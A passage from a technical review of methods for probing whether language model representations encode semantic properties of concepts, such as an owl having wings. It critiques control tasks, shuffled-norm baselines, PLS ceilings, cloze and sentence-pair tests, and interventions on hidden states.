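*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) develops the idea for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "owl" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising each word's tag. On hidden states from ELMo, a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time for real tags and 71.2% for random ones. A neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success with real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

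A probe can learn random tags in this test because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. Property inference uses different concepts for training and testing, so memorising doesn't help, and random labels should be unpredictable. Tikhomirova and Wulff found this for their 58 measures of words. When they shuffled the ratings among the words, the share of variance explained on held-out words was between −0.58 and −0.01. A negative value means the probe did worse than predicting the average rating for every word.

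They subtract this control score from the real one to get the probe's selectivity. A probe that explains 0.40 of the variance in the real ratings and scores −0.20 on the shuffled ones therefore has a selectivity of 0.60. Oddly, this gives a higher score to a probe that overfits the shuffled ratings more badly. The correction also changed where the best layers seemed to be. In encoders, the best layer was among the last fifth 30% of the time by variance explained, but only 7% of the time by selectivity.

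High selectivity doesn't rule out category shortcuts either. Random labels have no connection with categories, so a probe for "has wings" that only detected whether a concept is a bird would still score much higher than one trained on random labels. For property inference, it is therefore too strong to say, as Barez and colleagues do, that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

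*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. The paper's method, which trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier, was right 74% of the time on random part-of-speech tags. That result would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite.

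In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it. They measure the information in a representation by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate of this reduction, so they recommend using that probe, however complex it is.

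By their measure, a random vector for each word would contain as much information about the word's properties as a BERT vector does, because either is enough to identify the word, and its properties can then be looked up in the norms. The two kinds of vector differ when a probe is tested on held-out concepts, since nothing it learns from random vectors for "robin" and "eagle" applies to a random vector for "owl". The test therefore measures whether information has a form that carries over to new concepts, rather than how much information there is.

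### Norms filled with nonsense

Herasimchyk and colleagues began by reproducing the set-ups of two earlier studies, one of them *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*. They used PLS to predict the McRae, Buchanan and Binder norms from BERT's layer-0 vectors. They then ran it with different inputs and different norms:

- For a ceiling score, they gave PLS the norms themselves as input, so it predicted the owl's properties from the owl's properties.
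- For shuffled norms, they gave each concept as many properties as before, but chose the properties at random.
- For random numbers, they filled the entire table with noise, which also removed the zeros from the sparse norms.

| Norms | Measure | Real norms | Shuffled norms | Random numbers | Ceiling for real norms | Ceiling for shuffled norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | F1 on the top ten | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
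| Buchanan | F1 on the top ten | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Binder | ρ | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

They conclude from these figures that the method may limit the scores on the sparse norms more than the vectors do, because those scores are close to a very low ceiling. They also conclude that a score above that of random numbers does not show that the vectors contain the properties, because PLS can predict even random properties to some degree.

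### The popularity of properties

An F1 of 0.10 for random properties is surprisingly high. A McRae concept has 13.4 properties on average, out of 2,526. If every property were equally likely to be drawn, ten guesses would contain about 0.05 correct ones on average, and F1 would be about 0.005, a twentieth of the reported score.

The most likely explanation is that common properties stayed common, which would happen if the researchers drew properties from the list of concept-property pairs, where "is large" appears once for each large thing. A program could then predict the same ten common properties for every concept without using the vectors. To reach an F1 of 0.10, it would need about 1.2 correct predictions out of ten, so each of the ten properties would have to belong to about 63 concepts on average. This is realistic, since the 13 attributes that Rubinstein and colleagues took from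 the same norms averaged 61 concepts each. Herasimchyk and colleagues have published their code, so readers can check this explanation.

If this is right, the score on the shuffled norms is what a method can get from the popularity of properties alone, and a fixed list of popular properties would also score about 0.10 on the real norms. Rosenfeld and Erk's "property frequency" baseline is such a list. The BERT vectors would then account for the rise from 0.10 to 0.25, where the highest possible score is 0.27. On the Buchanan norms, they would account for a rise of 0.12 out of a possible 0.16.

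The Binder result has a similar explanation, since the average ratings already give a rough ranking for any word. Peng and colleagues got a within-word correlation of 0.32 from random vectors, almost the same as the 0.30 for the shuffled norms.

### Where the low ceiling comes from

A method given the answers scores only 0.27, which seems strange. The cutoff at ten predictions doesn't explain this, because with 13.4 properties per concept, ten correct predictions give an F1 of 2 × 10 / (10 + 13.4) = 0.85. A program that copied its input would score roughly the same.

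Rare properties explain only a little more. Two-thirds of the properties in the McRae list belong to a single concept, but they make up only 23% of the concept-property pairs. Another 13% of the properties belong to two concepts. Without both groups, about nine properties per concept remain, enough for an F1 of nearly 0.8.

Most of the remaining gap probably arises because PLS compresses each concept into *k* numbers. Herasimchyk and colleagues set *k* to 25 for the McRae norms. Even for the training concepts, F1 was only 0.33 at *k* = 25, compared with 0.79 at *k* = 300, so 25 numbers are too few to reproduce the McRae lists. A shortage of training concepts may further limit the achievable score.

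In a more direct check, Herasimchyk and colleagues filled the table of Binder norms with random numbers and used PLS to map it to itself, which gave a ρ of 0.52. PLS could get this score by copying as much of its input as fits through the bottleneck. If 20 numbers have to represent 62 unrelated ratings, the copy correlates with the original at about √(20/62) = 0.57. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead take the score as a sign that even random numbers contain some learnable structure in a small dataset.

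The ceiling therefore applies to one method at one setting, not to property inference in general. On the Buchanan norms, raising *k* from 80 to 300 brought the score with BERT vectors to 0.21, just below the ceiling of 0.22 at *k* = 80. The ceiling would presumably be higher at *k* = 300 too.

Herasimchyk and colleagues are right that such ceilings spoil comparisons between datasets. The scores of 0.25 for McRae and 0.18 for Buchanan do not show that BERT's vectors fit the McRae norms better, because the two ceilings differ by almost as much as the scores do. A score can still be informative when the ceiling is low. When BERT's vectors score nearly as high as the answers themselves, they may well contain most of the information this method can use.

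### Ravens that are fruit

In the McRae norms, a raven is a bird, an animal and a scavenger. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced such categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building, and left the other properties unchanged. They expected F1 to drop sharply, because categories are among the things word vectors are known to capture best. It fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they conclude that corrupting essential linguistic knowledge hardly affects the result.

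The drop looks less surprising once we count the categories. Devereux and colleagues found an average of 12.2 properties per concept, excluding categories, in the part of the McRae norms they compared with their own. The average for all the McRae concepts, including categories, is 13.4. This suggests that a typical concept has only one or two categories, though the raven has three.

An F1 of 0.25 means about 2.9 correct predictions per concept, or 22% of the listed properties. If PLS also found 22% of the real categories, they made up about 0.26 of those 2.9 correct predictions. Losing all of them would lower F1 to 0.23, which is the reported score. We would therefore expect this result if PLS predicted none of the false categories, such as "fruit" for ravens.

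This calculation is rough. Categories are usually easier to predict than other properties, so more than 22% of the real categories may have been correct, and the loss should have been larger. But removing a category from the top ten makes room for another property, which may be correct. PLS could also have predicted some of the random categories correctly if the common ones stayed common. Scoring the categories separately would show how well PLS predicted them before and after the change.

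The experiment shows that an average over all properties can hide serious errors in a few important ones, but not that the vectors predict false categories as well as true ones. The raven's entry kept properties such as having feathers, so the norms still contained plenty of evidence about which concepts are birds.

### Counting letters

In another control, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the dimension. "Owl" has three letters and "taste" has five, so the owl's rating for taste became 2. PLS predicted these numbers from BERT vectors with a ρ of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. The ceiling was 0.73. On its face, this is the most damaging of their results, because differences in word length have nothing to do with the properties of the concepts.

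The paper says the similar scores are probably due to the many tied values. But PLS rarely predicts exact ties, and ties in the recorded values can only lower the ρ that such predictions reach. It matters more whether the correlation is calculated within words or across them, which the paper does not specify. The score of 0.30 for shuffled ratings suggests that it is calculated within words, since no vector could predict which shuffled ratings a word would receive.

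Within a word, a program can do fairly well without knowing how long the word is, because dimension names like "pain" and "taste" are close in length to most words, while "communication" is far from nearly all of them. We can test this on Chersoni and colleagues' full list of dimensions by using the correct order for a six-letter word for every other word. This fixed order correlates at about 0.7 with the correct order for words of five or seven letters, but only at about 0.2 for words of four or eight letters.

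A fixed order therefore explains much of the score of 0.71 but probably not all of it. The rest may come from information about word length in the BERT vectors. Long words are more likely to be split into several tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged the vectors of those tokens, which could leave a trace of length. In that case, the control isn't free of knowledge, because PLS may have read a true fact about the word "owl" from its vector, even though that fact is irrelevant to the animal. *Probing via Prompting* raises a similar doubt about random tags.

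A cleaner control would give each word another word's full set of ratings. This preserves the average ratings but removes any connection between a word and its ratings, including one through word length. Researchers could also calculate the correlation across words, so that predicting the same ratings for every word would not produce a high score.

Chersoni and colleagues had already reported both kinds of correlation for the real Binder ratings:

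| Input | ρ within words | ρ across words | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| GloVe | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Random vectors | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.73 |

Random vectors score 0.20 within words because the regression can predict each property's average rating, which already correlates with the ratings of individual words. The averages alone would score higher, because the regression also fitted noise in the random vectors, which made its predictions less accurate. The averages don't help when the correlation is computed across words, yet BERT's correlation hardly falls. BERT's vectors came from the last layer of a larger version of the model and were averaged over 1,000 sentences per word, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the layer-0 vectors, but it does show that a high score on the Binder norms need not be an artefact of the measure.

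### Similarity or properties?

Herasimchyk and colleagues also scored their controls by neighbourhood accuracy, which checks whether the predicted properties of the owl place it near the right concepts. The table adds the score that random choice would give:

| Norms | Real norms | Shuffled norms | Word lengths | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
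| Binder | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The shuffled norms now score exactly at chance, because a list of popular properties doesn't help find the owl's neighbours. Word lengths remain above chance, which suggests that the vectors contain some information about length. A neural network separates the real properties from word lengths less clearly than PLS does. On the McRae norms, it scored 0.36 for the real properties and 0.33 for word lengths.

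From these results, Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the mapping captures which concepts are similar but not the properties that make them similar. They argue that one cannot tell from a cosine why two concepts are close. A robin and an eagle may be as close to each other as a hammer and a saw, the birds because of their wings and beaks and the tools because of their handles and metal. The norms and the embeddings may both place the robin near the eagle simply because both reflect categories. On this view, the norms and the embeddings correlate because they have a common cause, and the match between them does not explain what the embeddings contain.

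The argument is a sound warning, but neighbourhood accuracy doesn't separate similarity from properties as clearly as the argument suggests. The measure compares the property list predicted for the owl with the recorded lists of other concepts. The predicted list can be close to the robin's only if it gives high values to properties recorded for the robin. A good score therefore requires predicting many of the right properties, or at least those that the owl shares with its neighbours.

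The predictions can also contain more detail than the neighbourhood. For each word, Chersoni and colleagues ranked the recorded ratings of all 534 words by similarity to the predicted ratings. With BERT vectors, the correct word came first 30% of the time and was in the top ten 76% of the time. With random vectors, the figures were 0% and 1%. A mapping that used only each word's broad category could hardly pick out the right word so often, although one that used finer categories might.

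The geometry includes any direction that separates dangerous animals from harmless ones, as well as the overall similarity between two animals. None of these controls tests for such a direction, but Sommerauer's hard cases do, and the low scores on them support the conclusion of Herasimchyk and colleagues better than the shuffled norms do.

Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the argument in stronger terms in a 2026 paper about two interpretability methods that had not worked for them. They write that shuffled norms reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones. But in their table, the shuffled norms score 0.10 and the real ones 0.25 for McRae, 0.06 and 0.18 for Buchanan, and 0.30 and 0.74 for Binder, so the real norms always score at least 2.4 times as high. They also call the neighbourhood scores of the shuffled norms competitive, although these are no better than chance. Their general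 advice, to test whether a method can explain anything before relying on it, doesn't depend on these claims. Nobody appears to have published a reply to either paper.

### Controls that would settle more

A study of property inference should report the score a program can get without using the vector, either by predicting the most common properties or by predicting the average ratings. It should also shuffle whole property lists among the concepts, so that the owl might get the kettle's complete list. This keeps combinations such as feathers and beaks together, which drawing properties one by one would not. The shuffled norms then differ from the real ones only in which vector goes with which list.

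Herasimchyk and colleagues corrupted the norms but did not try to predict the real norms from random vectors, which would show how much the vectors contribute. Vectors from an untrained network are a stricter control, because they can preserve similarities already in the network's input. Oneata and colleagues got 15 points from an untrained image network. If they had corrected only for how common each property is, they would have attributed those points to training.

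A ceiling score is useful if researchers report it for several values of *k*, along with the score for copying the input. If the ceiling rises steeply with *k*, the bottleneck is limiting the score. Researchers should also score each property separately across concepts, because an average over whole lists can hide a complete failure on categories or on danger.

None of these controls would detect a category shortcut, but two controls from a different field could be adapted to do so. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The first control gives all the states at one position the same random label,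 which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

For property inference, categories would take the place of positions. The first control would give each category a random label, so all birds might count as dangerous and all vehicles as harmless. The score would show how well a probe can do by recognising categories. In the second, the researcher would shuffle the real danger labels among the animals, and separately among the tools, so that each category keeps its share of dangerous things. A probe that had learned only these shares would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. To do better on the real labels, it would have to distinguish dangerous members of a category from harmless ones, such as tigers from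 zebras.

The second control cannot test every property. All birds have wings, so shuffling "has wings" among the birds changes nothing, and a probe would get the same score before and after the shuffle, whatever the vectors contained. Even for danger, the norms must include enough dangerous and harmless members of each category. With only three or four dangerous animals, a single shuffle might by chance produce a pattern that is easy to learn, so researchers would need to shuffle many times and compare the real score with the full range of shuffled scores.

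## Do models state and use the properties their representations carry?

Even a well-controlled probe score doesn't show whether the language model would write that an owl has wings. Researchers can check this by looking at the words the model predicts. They can also change its hidden states to test whether it uses the information a probe finds there.

### Filling in the blank

A cloze test gives a model a sentence with a missing word and ranks the possible words by the probability the model assigns them. It needs no trained classifier. In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) built such sentences from the CSLB norms for 266 concepts. They began with one property, as in "A ___ has fur", and added more until the sentence listed ten. When the concept was bear, the larger RoBERTa model's top prediction was "dog" after one property, "cat"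 after three and "bear" after eight.

They scored each prediction by the reciprocal of the correct word's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The larger RoBERTa averaged 0.23 when given one property. When given ten, two versions of RoBERTa and two of BERT each averaged between 0.5 and 0.85. Visual properties helped less than functional or encyclopedic ones, but they also belong to about twice as many concepts on average, so each one rules out fewer candidates.

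The models did worse at the reverse task, naming properties of a given concept. For "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", RoBERTa's top five words were "teeth", "claws", "eyes", "ears" and "horns". People most often answered "fur", which was not among the five. Across all such sentences, RoBERTa's mean average precision was 0.50 for "made of", 0.32 for "has" and 0.19 for "is".

These lower scores don't show that the model lacks the information. A list of ten properties fits very few concepts, but a bear has countless properties. The people whose answers make up the norms left out many obvious ones, such as eyes and ears, which therefore counted as errors here. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Without "Everyone knows that", RoBERTa's score for "has" fell by nearly 0.3, partly because "has" can also introduce a verb, as in "has arrived".

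In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Marianna Apidianaki and Aina Garí Soler ran both a cloze test and a classifier on BERT. The cloze test checked, for 509 nouns from the McRae norms, whether any adjective listed for the noun was among BERT's ten most probable words. The best template, "most balloons are ___", succeeded for 56% of the nouns. Two of the singular templates did worse than taking the words that most often precede the noun in a large collection of text. For mittens, the norms list "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT's predictions included "white", "thick" and "thin", which are reasonable but count as wrong.

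The classifier received an adjective along with the noun and decided whether the adjective describes a typical property, such as "red" for a strawberry, as opposed to "rotten". It was right 65.8% of the time using BERT's frozen vectors, compared with 56% to 59% using two kinds of word embedding and about 50% for always answering "typical". Retraining BERT on the task raised accuracy to 69.7%. None of the test adjectives appeared in training, so the classifier could not succeed by remembering which adjectives tend to be typical.

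Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that cloze tests have difficulty retrieving knowledge that BERT can use once it has seen examples of the task. But in the cloze test, BERT has to rank "red" above nearly every other word in its vocabulary, whereas the classifier only has to judge whether "red" is typical of the noun. The wording of the sentences may also have given the classifier an unintended clue. For 588 of the 1,566 pairs, the researchers found no natural sentence and used a template such as "raspberries are edible". Some of the untypical pairs came from web text, where a sentence was normally available, so pairs in templates were more likely to be typical.

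### Which of two sentences is more probable?

A sentence-pair test avoids the problem of many correct answers by holding the property fixed and changing only the concept. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) compares the probability a model gives to "can fly" after "A robin" with the probability it gives after "A penguin", and counts the model as correct if the first is higher. Because both probabilities are for the same words, a common or short property has no advantage. The method also works for properties that are several words long, which don't fit in a single blank.

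Misra and colleagues also argue that sentence pairs are more precise than probes. In their data, the properties "is an animal", "breathes" and "grows" apply to exactly the same concepts. Probes for these properties are therefore trained on identical labels and give identical results, even if the model has learned one property much better than the others. Each sentence names the property, so the model's predictions for the three can differ.

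The dataset has 49,280 pairs of concepts covering 3,645 properties. It is based on the CSLB norms, but the researchers filled in missing properties by hand. For example, people had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. Each concept that has a property is paired with four that lack it, three similar and one random. For the property of having stripes, the zebra is paired with the horse, the deer and the giraffe, chosen by different measures of similarity, and with the bat, chosen at random.

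The 22 models averaged 68.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the success came from easy pairs, such as a bear and a bottle for "can breathe". When the wrong concept was similar, as with a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal", no model exceeded 76%. The best model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, preferred the right concept over all four wrong ones 53% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. These results resemble the pattern in Sommerauer's hard cases, although they don't involve a probe.

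A correct preference is a weak form of stating a property, because a model can give "is a mammal" a higher probability after "walrus" than after "shark" and still be unlikely to write the phrase after either word.

*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated these pairs into 17 languages and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in three ways: asking the model which concept has the property, comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences, and training a probe to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones using the hidden state of the last token. With every method, scores were high when the wrong concept was random, such as a wren instead of a toaster for heating food, and fell when it was a coffee maker, a kettle or a refrigerator.

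The sentence probabilities and the probe's scores correlated highly, and He and colleagues infer that the probabilities closely follow the model's internal representations. However, the scores could correlate because some languages and some kinds of pair are harder for both methods, even if the methods succeed on different sentences. The probe also took whole sentences that named the property as input, so its score doesn't measure what can be inferred from the vector for "toaster" alone.

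### If a wug is a robin

A model may give "a robin can fly" a high probability simply because the sentence occurs in its training text. To rule this out, Misra and colleagues used a made-up word, comparing "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with the same text about a penguin. The model has to pass the property from the robin to the wug, which psychologists call property inheritance.

Adding the made-up word did not lower average accuracy, which was 68.9%, compared with 67.1% for the same animals without it. The models also got the right answer for 41.3% of the items they had failed in the simpler test. Misra and colleagues take this as a sign of superficial strategies, because a model should not be able to pass on a property that it doesn't attribute to the robin. But guessing would be right 50% of the time on those items, so some of these successes may be due to chance.

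Adding a distracting sentence hurt performance far more. The test compares the probability of "can fly" for the wug and for the dax after the text "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." Both animals appear in the text, so a model has to keep track of which made-up word goes with which animal and can't succeed by associating "fly" with "robin".

| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals, no made-up word | 67.1% |
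| One made-up word | 68.9% |
| Distractor before the relevant sentence | 59.2% |
| Distractor after the relevant sentence | 47.2% |

The errors behind the last average were systematic. On items it had passed in the simplest test, GPT-J scored about 24% when the distractor came second, far worse than guessing. A model that always favoured the most recently introduced word would score 0% when the distractor came second and 100% when it came first. The large decoders behaved partly like this, and the tendency grew with size. On a small sample of the data, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did worse than guessing when the distractor came second.

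These models are several generations old, and current ones may not have the same limits. The researchers also gave them no instructions or examples, and did not test whether such distractions affect people. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) still lists COMPS among its tests, but for models deliberately trained on limited amounts of text.

### Learning that robins can dax

Property inheritance runs from a category to its members. People also generalise from one member to others, which psychologists call property induction. For example, people who are told that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it and are less sure about whales. A probe that uses the category shortcut learns the link between birds and wings from its labels, whereas induction experiments test whether the language model itself makes such generalisations.

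In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) first retrained BERT, RoBERTa and a related model to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. On properties absent from this training, the models reached an F1 of 0.78 to 0.79, compared with 0.67 for always answering "true", since half the sentences were true. They then trained each model briefly on a new sentence, such as "a robin can dax", and tested whether it extended the new ability to other animals. The models did so more readily for other birds than for non-birds.

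Retraining on true and false sentences might have encouraged this, so Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary next-word prediction in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight entities, arranged them in a tree of categories and gave each category its own made-up properties. They then continued training two families of models on text, 2% to 4% of which consisted of sentences stating these properties. The text never named a category, so the only evidence of the tree was which entities shared properties.

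One further property appeared in the training text with only one entity. After training, the models gave this property a higher probability for the entity's closest relative than they gave comparable properties from other branches. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. The models had therefore learned the categories from the pattern of shared properties and used them to generalise, without any labels from a probe.

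The hidden states had the same structure. Sobotka and colleagues grouped the eight entities by the similarity of their vectors at layer 8 of 16 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and recovered the whole tree. The procedure failed before the models had seen the invented facts. This result connects representation and behaviour more closely than a probe does, but it is still a correlation, because nobody changed the vectors to see whether the generalisation would change.

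Larger models generalised less when trained on the same amount of text. They learned the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model that can memorise every fact quickly has less need to represent what the entities share. If so, a larger model may be better at stating facts about owls from its training text without being better at extending them to an unfamiliar bird. However, the experiment used only eight invented entities, and real birds share far more properties.

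### Does a model accept its own list?

Someone who lists five properties of an owl should later agree that owls have them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) checks ten large models for this kind of consistency, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model gives an example of a concept along with a list of attributes, and the same model then judges whether the example has all of them. An agreement score of 0 means chance, and 1 means the model always accepts its own list.

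The ten models averaged 0.78 for lists of true attributes, 0.91 for lists of wrong attributes and 0.77 for a test of whether something has a given property. If chance is 50%, as it is for yes-or-no questions, 0.78 means that the models accepted about 89% of their own lists. GPT-5.2 scored 0.91 for true attributes but 0.68 on the property test. With only about 33 trials per model and test, small differences between models mean little.

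In one failure, a Gemini model described the six-yard line in a football stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then judged that its own example did not fit the list. One doubtful attribute is enough for a rejection, and "frequently observed" is debatable. Some disagreements may therefore resemble people's disagreements over whether a leopard is yellow.

The results are only loosely relevant to concepts such as owls and knives. The 491 concepts come from examination and professional questions, and Mancoridis and Hitzig define a concept as a reusable rule, category or principle, such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, if it lists a false property and then accepts it. In the medical data, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified, but within a single model, consistency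 on a concept did not predict mistakes on it.

### Do hidden states contain more than the output shows?

A model might represent a property correctly and still give the wrong answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report such a gap for multiple-choice questions in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of fifty questions, they ran a model on the question with its correct answer and with wrong answers, then subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the correct answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction. For a new question, they chose the answer whose hidden state lay furthest along that direction.

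On school science questions, this method was right 66.5% of the time for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer the model rated most probable. For a small Llama model, the figures were 44.7% and 35.0%. The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where they ranged from 38 to 52 percentage points across five models.

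The comparison is uneven because only the direction was found using labelled questions, fifty of them. The direction can therefore reflect what correct answers look like in that particular test, as well as whether they are true. An answer's probability also depends on how common its wording is, so it is a poor guide to what the model would reply if asked directly.

None of the questions specifically concerned the properties of everyday concepts, and the results may not carry over to them. The directions for different tests were nearly at right angles in two of the three models compared, and a direction found on science questions did not work on TruthfulQA. Researchers could test the idea on properties by finding a direction from true and false sentences about some concepts, then comparing it with sentence probabilities on COMPS pairs about other concepts and properties.

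### Readable but unused

Suppose the hidden state for "tiger" is (3, 1) and the one for "zebra" is (3, 0), where the first number is high for animals and the second records danger. A probe can read danger perfectly from the second number. Whether the model uses it depends on the later layers:

- If they score the word "dangerous" as 4 times the second number, the tiger gets 4 and the zebra gets 0.
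- If they score it as the first number alone, both animals get 3, and the information about danger has no effect.

The hidden states and the probe's accuracy are the same in both cases. The researcher can tell the cases apart only by changing the second number and letting the model finish its computation. Setting that number to 0 for the tiger lowers the score from 4 to 0 in the first case and leaves the score at 3 in the second.

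In a real model, the information usually lies along a direction spread over many numbers. If *d* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces the hidden state *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

which removes everything that lies along *d* and leaves the rest unchanged. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues applied this idea: they located a direction with a probe, removed it and measured how much the model's performance changed.

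The model may use the property even if removing the direction changes nothing. If a third number also recorded danger and the later layers used that one, removing the second would have no effect. A change can also occur when the model doesn't use the property, because the direction may carry something else, such as being an animal. Researchers therefore need to remove other directions for comparison and check that unrelated predictions stay the same.

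*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) identifies a concept by which numbers in the hidden state are typically positive and which are negative. Flipping these signs while the model was running lowered the output scores of the concept's target words in all four models tested. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen numbers, or of a different concept's numbers, had no effect. The edit worked only when it changed at least 200 to 500 numbers, and it could suppress a concept but not introduce one.

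Interventions can also fail for technical reasons. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to change a model's final answer by pushing its hidden states in a direction found by a probe. The procedure failed a check set in advance, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it. In another experiment, they changed which answer the model was about to mention in its written reasoning. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. The study concerns reasoning problems, but the same confusion could arise with concepts. A probe might detect that the word "dangerous" is about to appear rather than that the tiger is dangerous.

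Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, examined GPT-2's hidden states when it is about to predict a concept's name. For each word, they averaged the states from just before it and, separately, those from just after it, over up to 500 sentences. On one standard test, similarities between the vectors from before the word correlated with human similarity judgements at up to 0.44, compared with 0.75 for those from after it. The state from which GPT-2 predicts a word therefore already reflects some of the word's meaning. Some of that information may be about the context rather than the word, since a sentence about milking is about cows whatever word comes next.

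### Swapping part of a hidden state

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, combined a test of models' answers with an intervention. They asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The correct answer is "yes" only if the second thing (here, robins) belongs to the category (birds). The pairs for which the correct answer was "no" were either similar, like birds and bees, or dissimilar, like birds and cabinets.

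Both category membership and similarity affected the models' answers. The models were right on 79% to 90% of the pairs, depending on the model and the similarity measure. They were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two things were similar, for both members and non-members of the category. Llama 3 even leaned towards "yes" on average for non-members that people consider similar to the category.

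To find where a model represents membership, Rodriguez and colleagues swapped part of one hidden state for part of another:

1. Run the model on a question about birds and orchids, where the answer should be "no".
2. Run it on a question about birds and robins, where the answer should be "yes".
3. Copy part of the hidden state at one layer and token from the robin run into the orchid run.
4. Let the orchid run continue, and check whether its answer is now "yes".

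The relevant information may be spread across the hidden state, so the method learns a rotation that gathers it into a few coordinates and copies only those. The researchers trained the rotation on 3,000 questions and tested it on others. Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the largest Gemma model. Swaps at the category's name had little effect. Because training a rotation might produce a spurious effect, the researchers repeated the procedure with "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". The scores were always lower.

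They then tested the swaps on hard pairs only, which combine untypical members of a category with non-members that resemble it. The table gives the share of correct answers, with similarity based on people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out:

| Model | Without a swap, all pairs | After a swap, all pairs | After a swap, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
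| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop in the last column that category membership and similarity are entangled in the part of the hidden state that the model uses. A simpler possibility is that the drop comes from the model's own mistakes. The first two columns are almost the same, so a swap seems to succeed about as often as the model answers correctly by itself. If a model wrongly treats a bee as a bird, copying the relevant part of its hidden state should produce the answer "yes", which counts as a failure because bees are not birds. Scoring each swap against the model's own answer to the other question would show whether the swap failed or correctly transferred a mistake.

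Under either reading, the experiment shows that changing a small part of the hidden state changes the inference, which no probe can show. But the model here uses information about whether a robin is a bird, not about a property such as having wings. The experiment uses "daxable" because the model has learned nothing about that property.

### Relations between words

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used probes and sparse autoencoders to examine category membership and three other relations between words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and can approximately rebuild the hidden state from that list. Each number in the list, called a feature, often responds to something more specific and easier to interpret than a single number in the hidden state does.

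They took 1,000 pairs of words from WordNet for each relation and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". A probe then had to identify the relation from the average hidden state of the sentence. For the interventions, they chose up to 296 of 32,768 features for each relation. They either set these features to zero or added them to the hidden states of unrelated pairs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

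| Relation | Example | Probe accuracy, best layer | Increase in probe choosing the relation after adding features | Pairs for which the probe stopped choosing it after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | happy, sad | 0.98 | 79 points | 62% |
| More specific | dog, beagle | 0.84 | 75 points | 41% |
| More general | dog, animal | 0.75 | 69 points | 35% |
| Same meaning | happy, joyful | 0.74 | 66 points | 24% |

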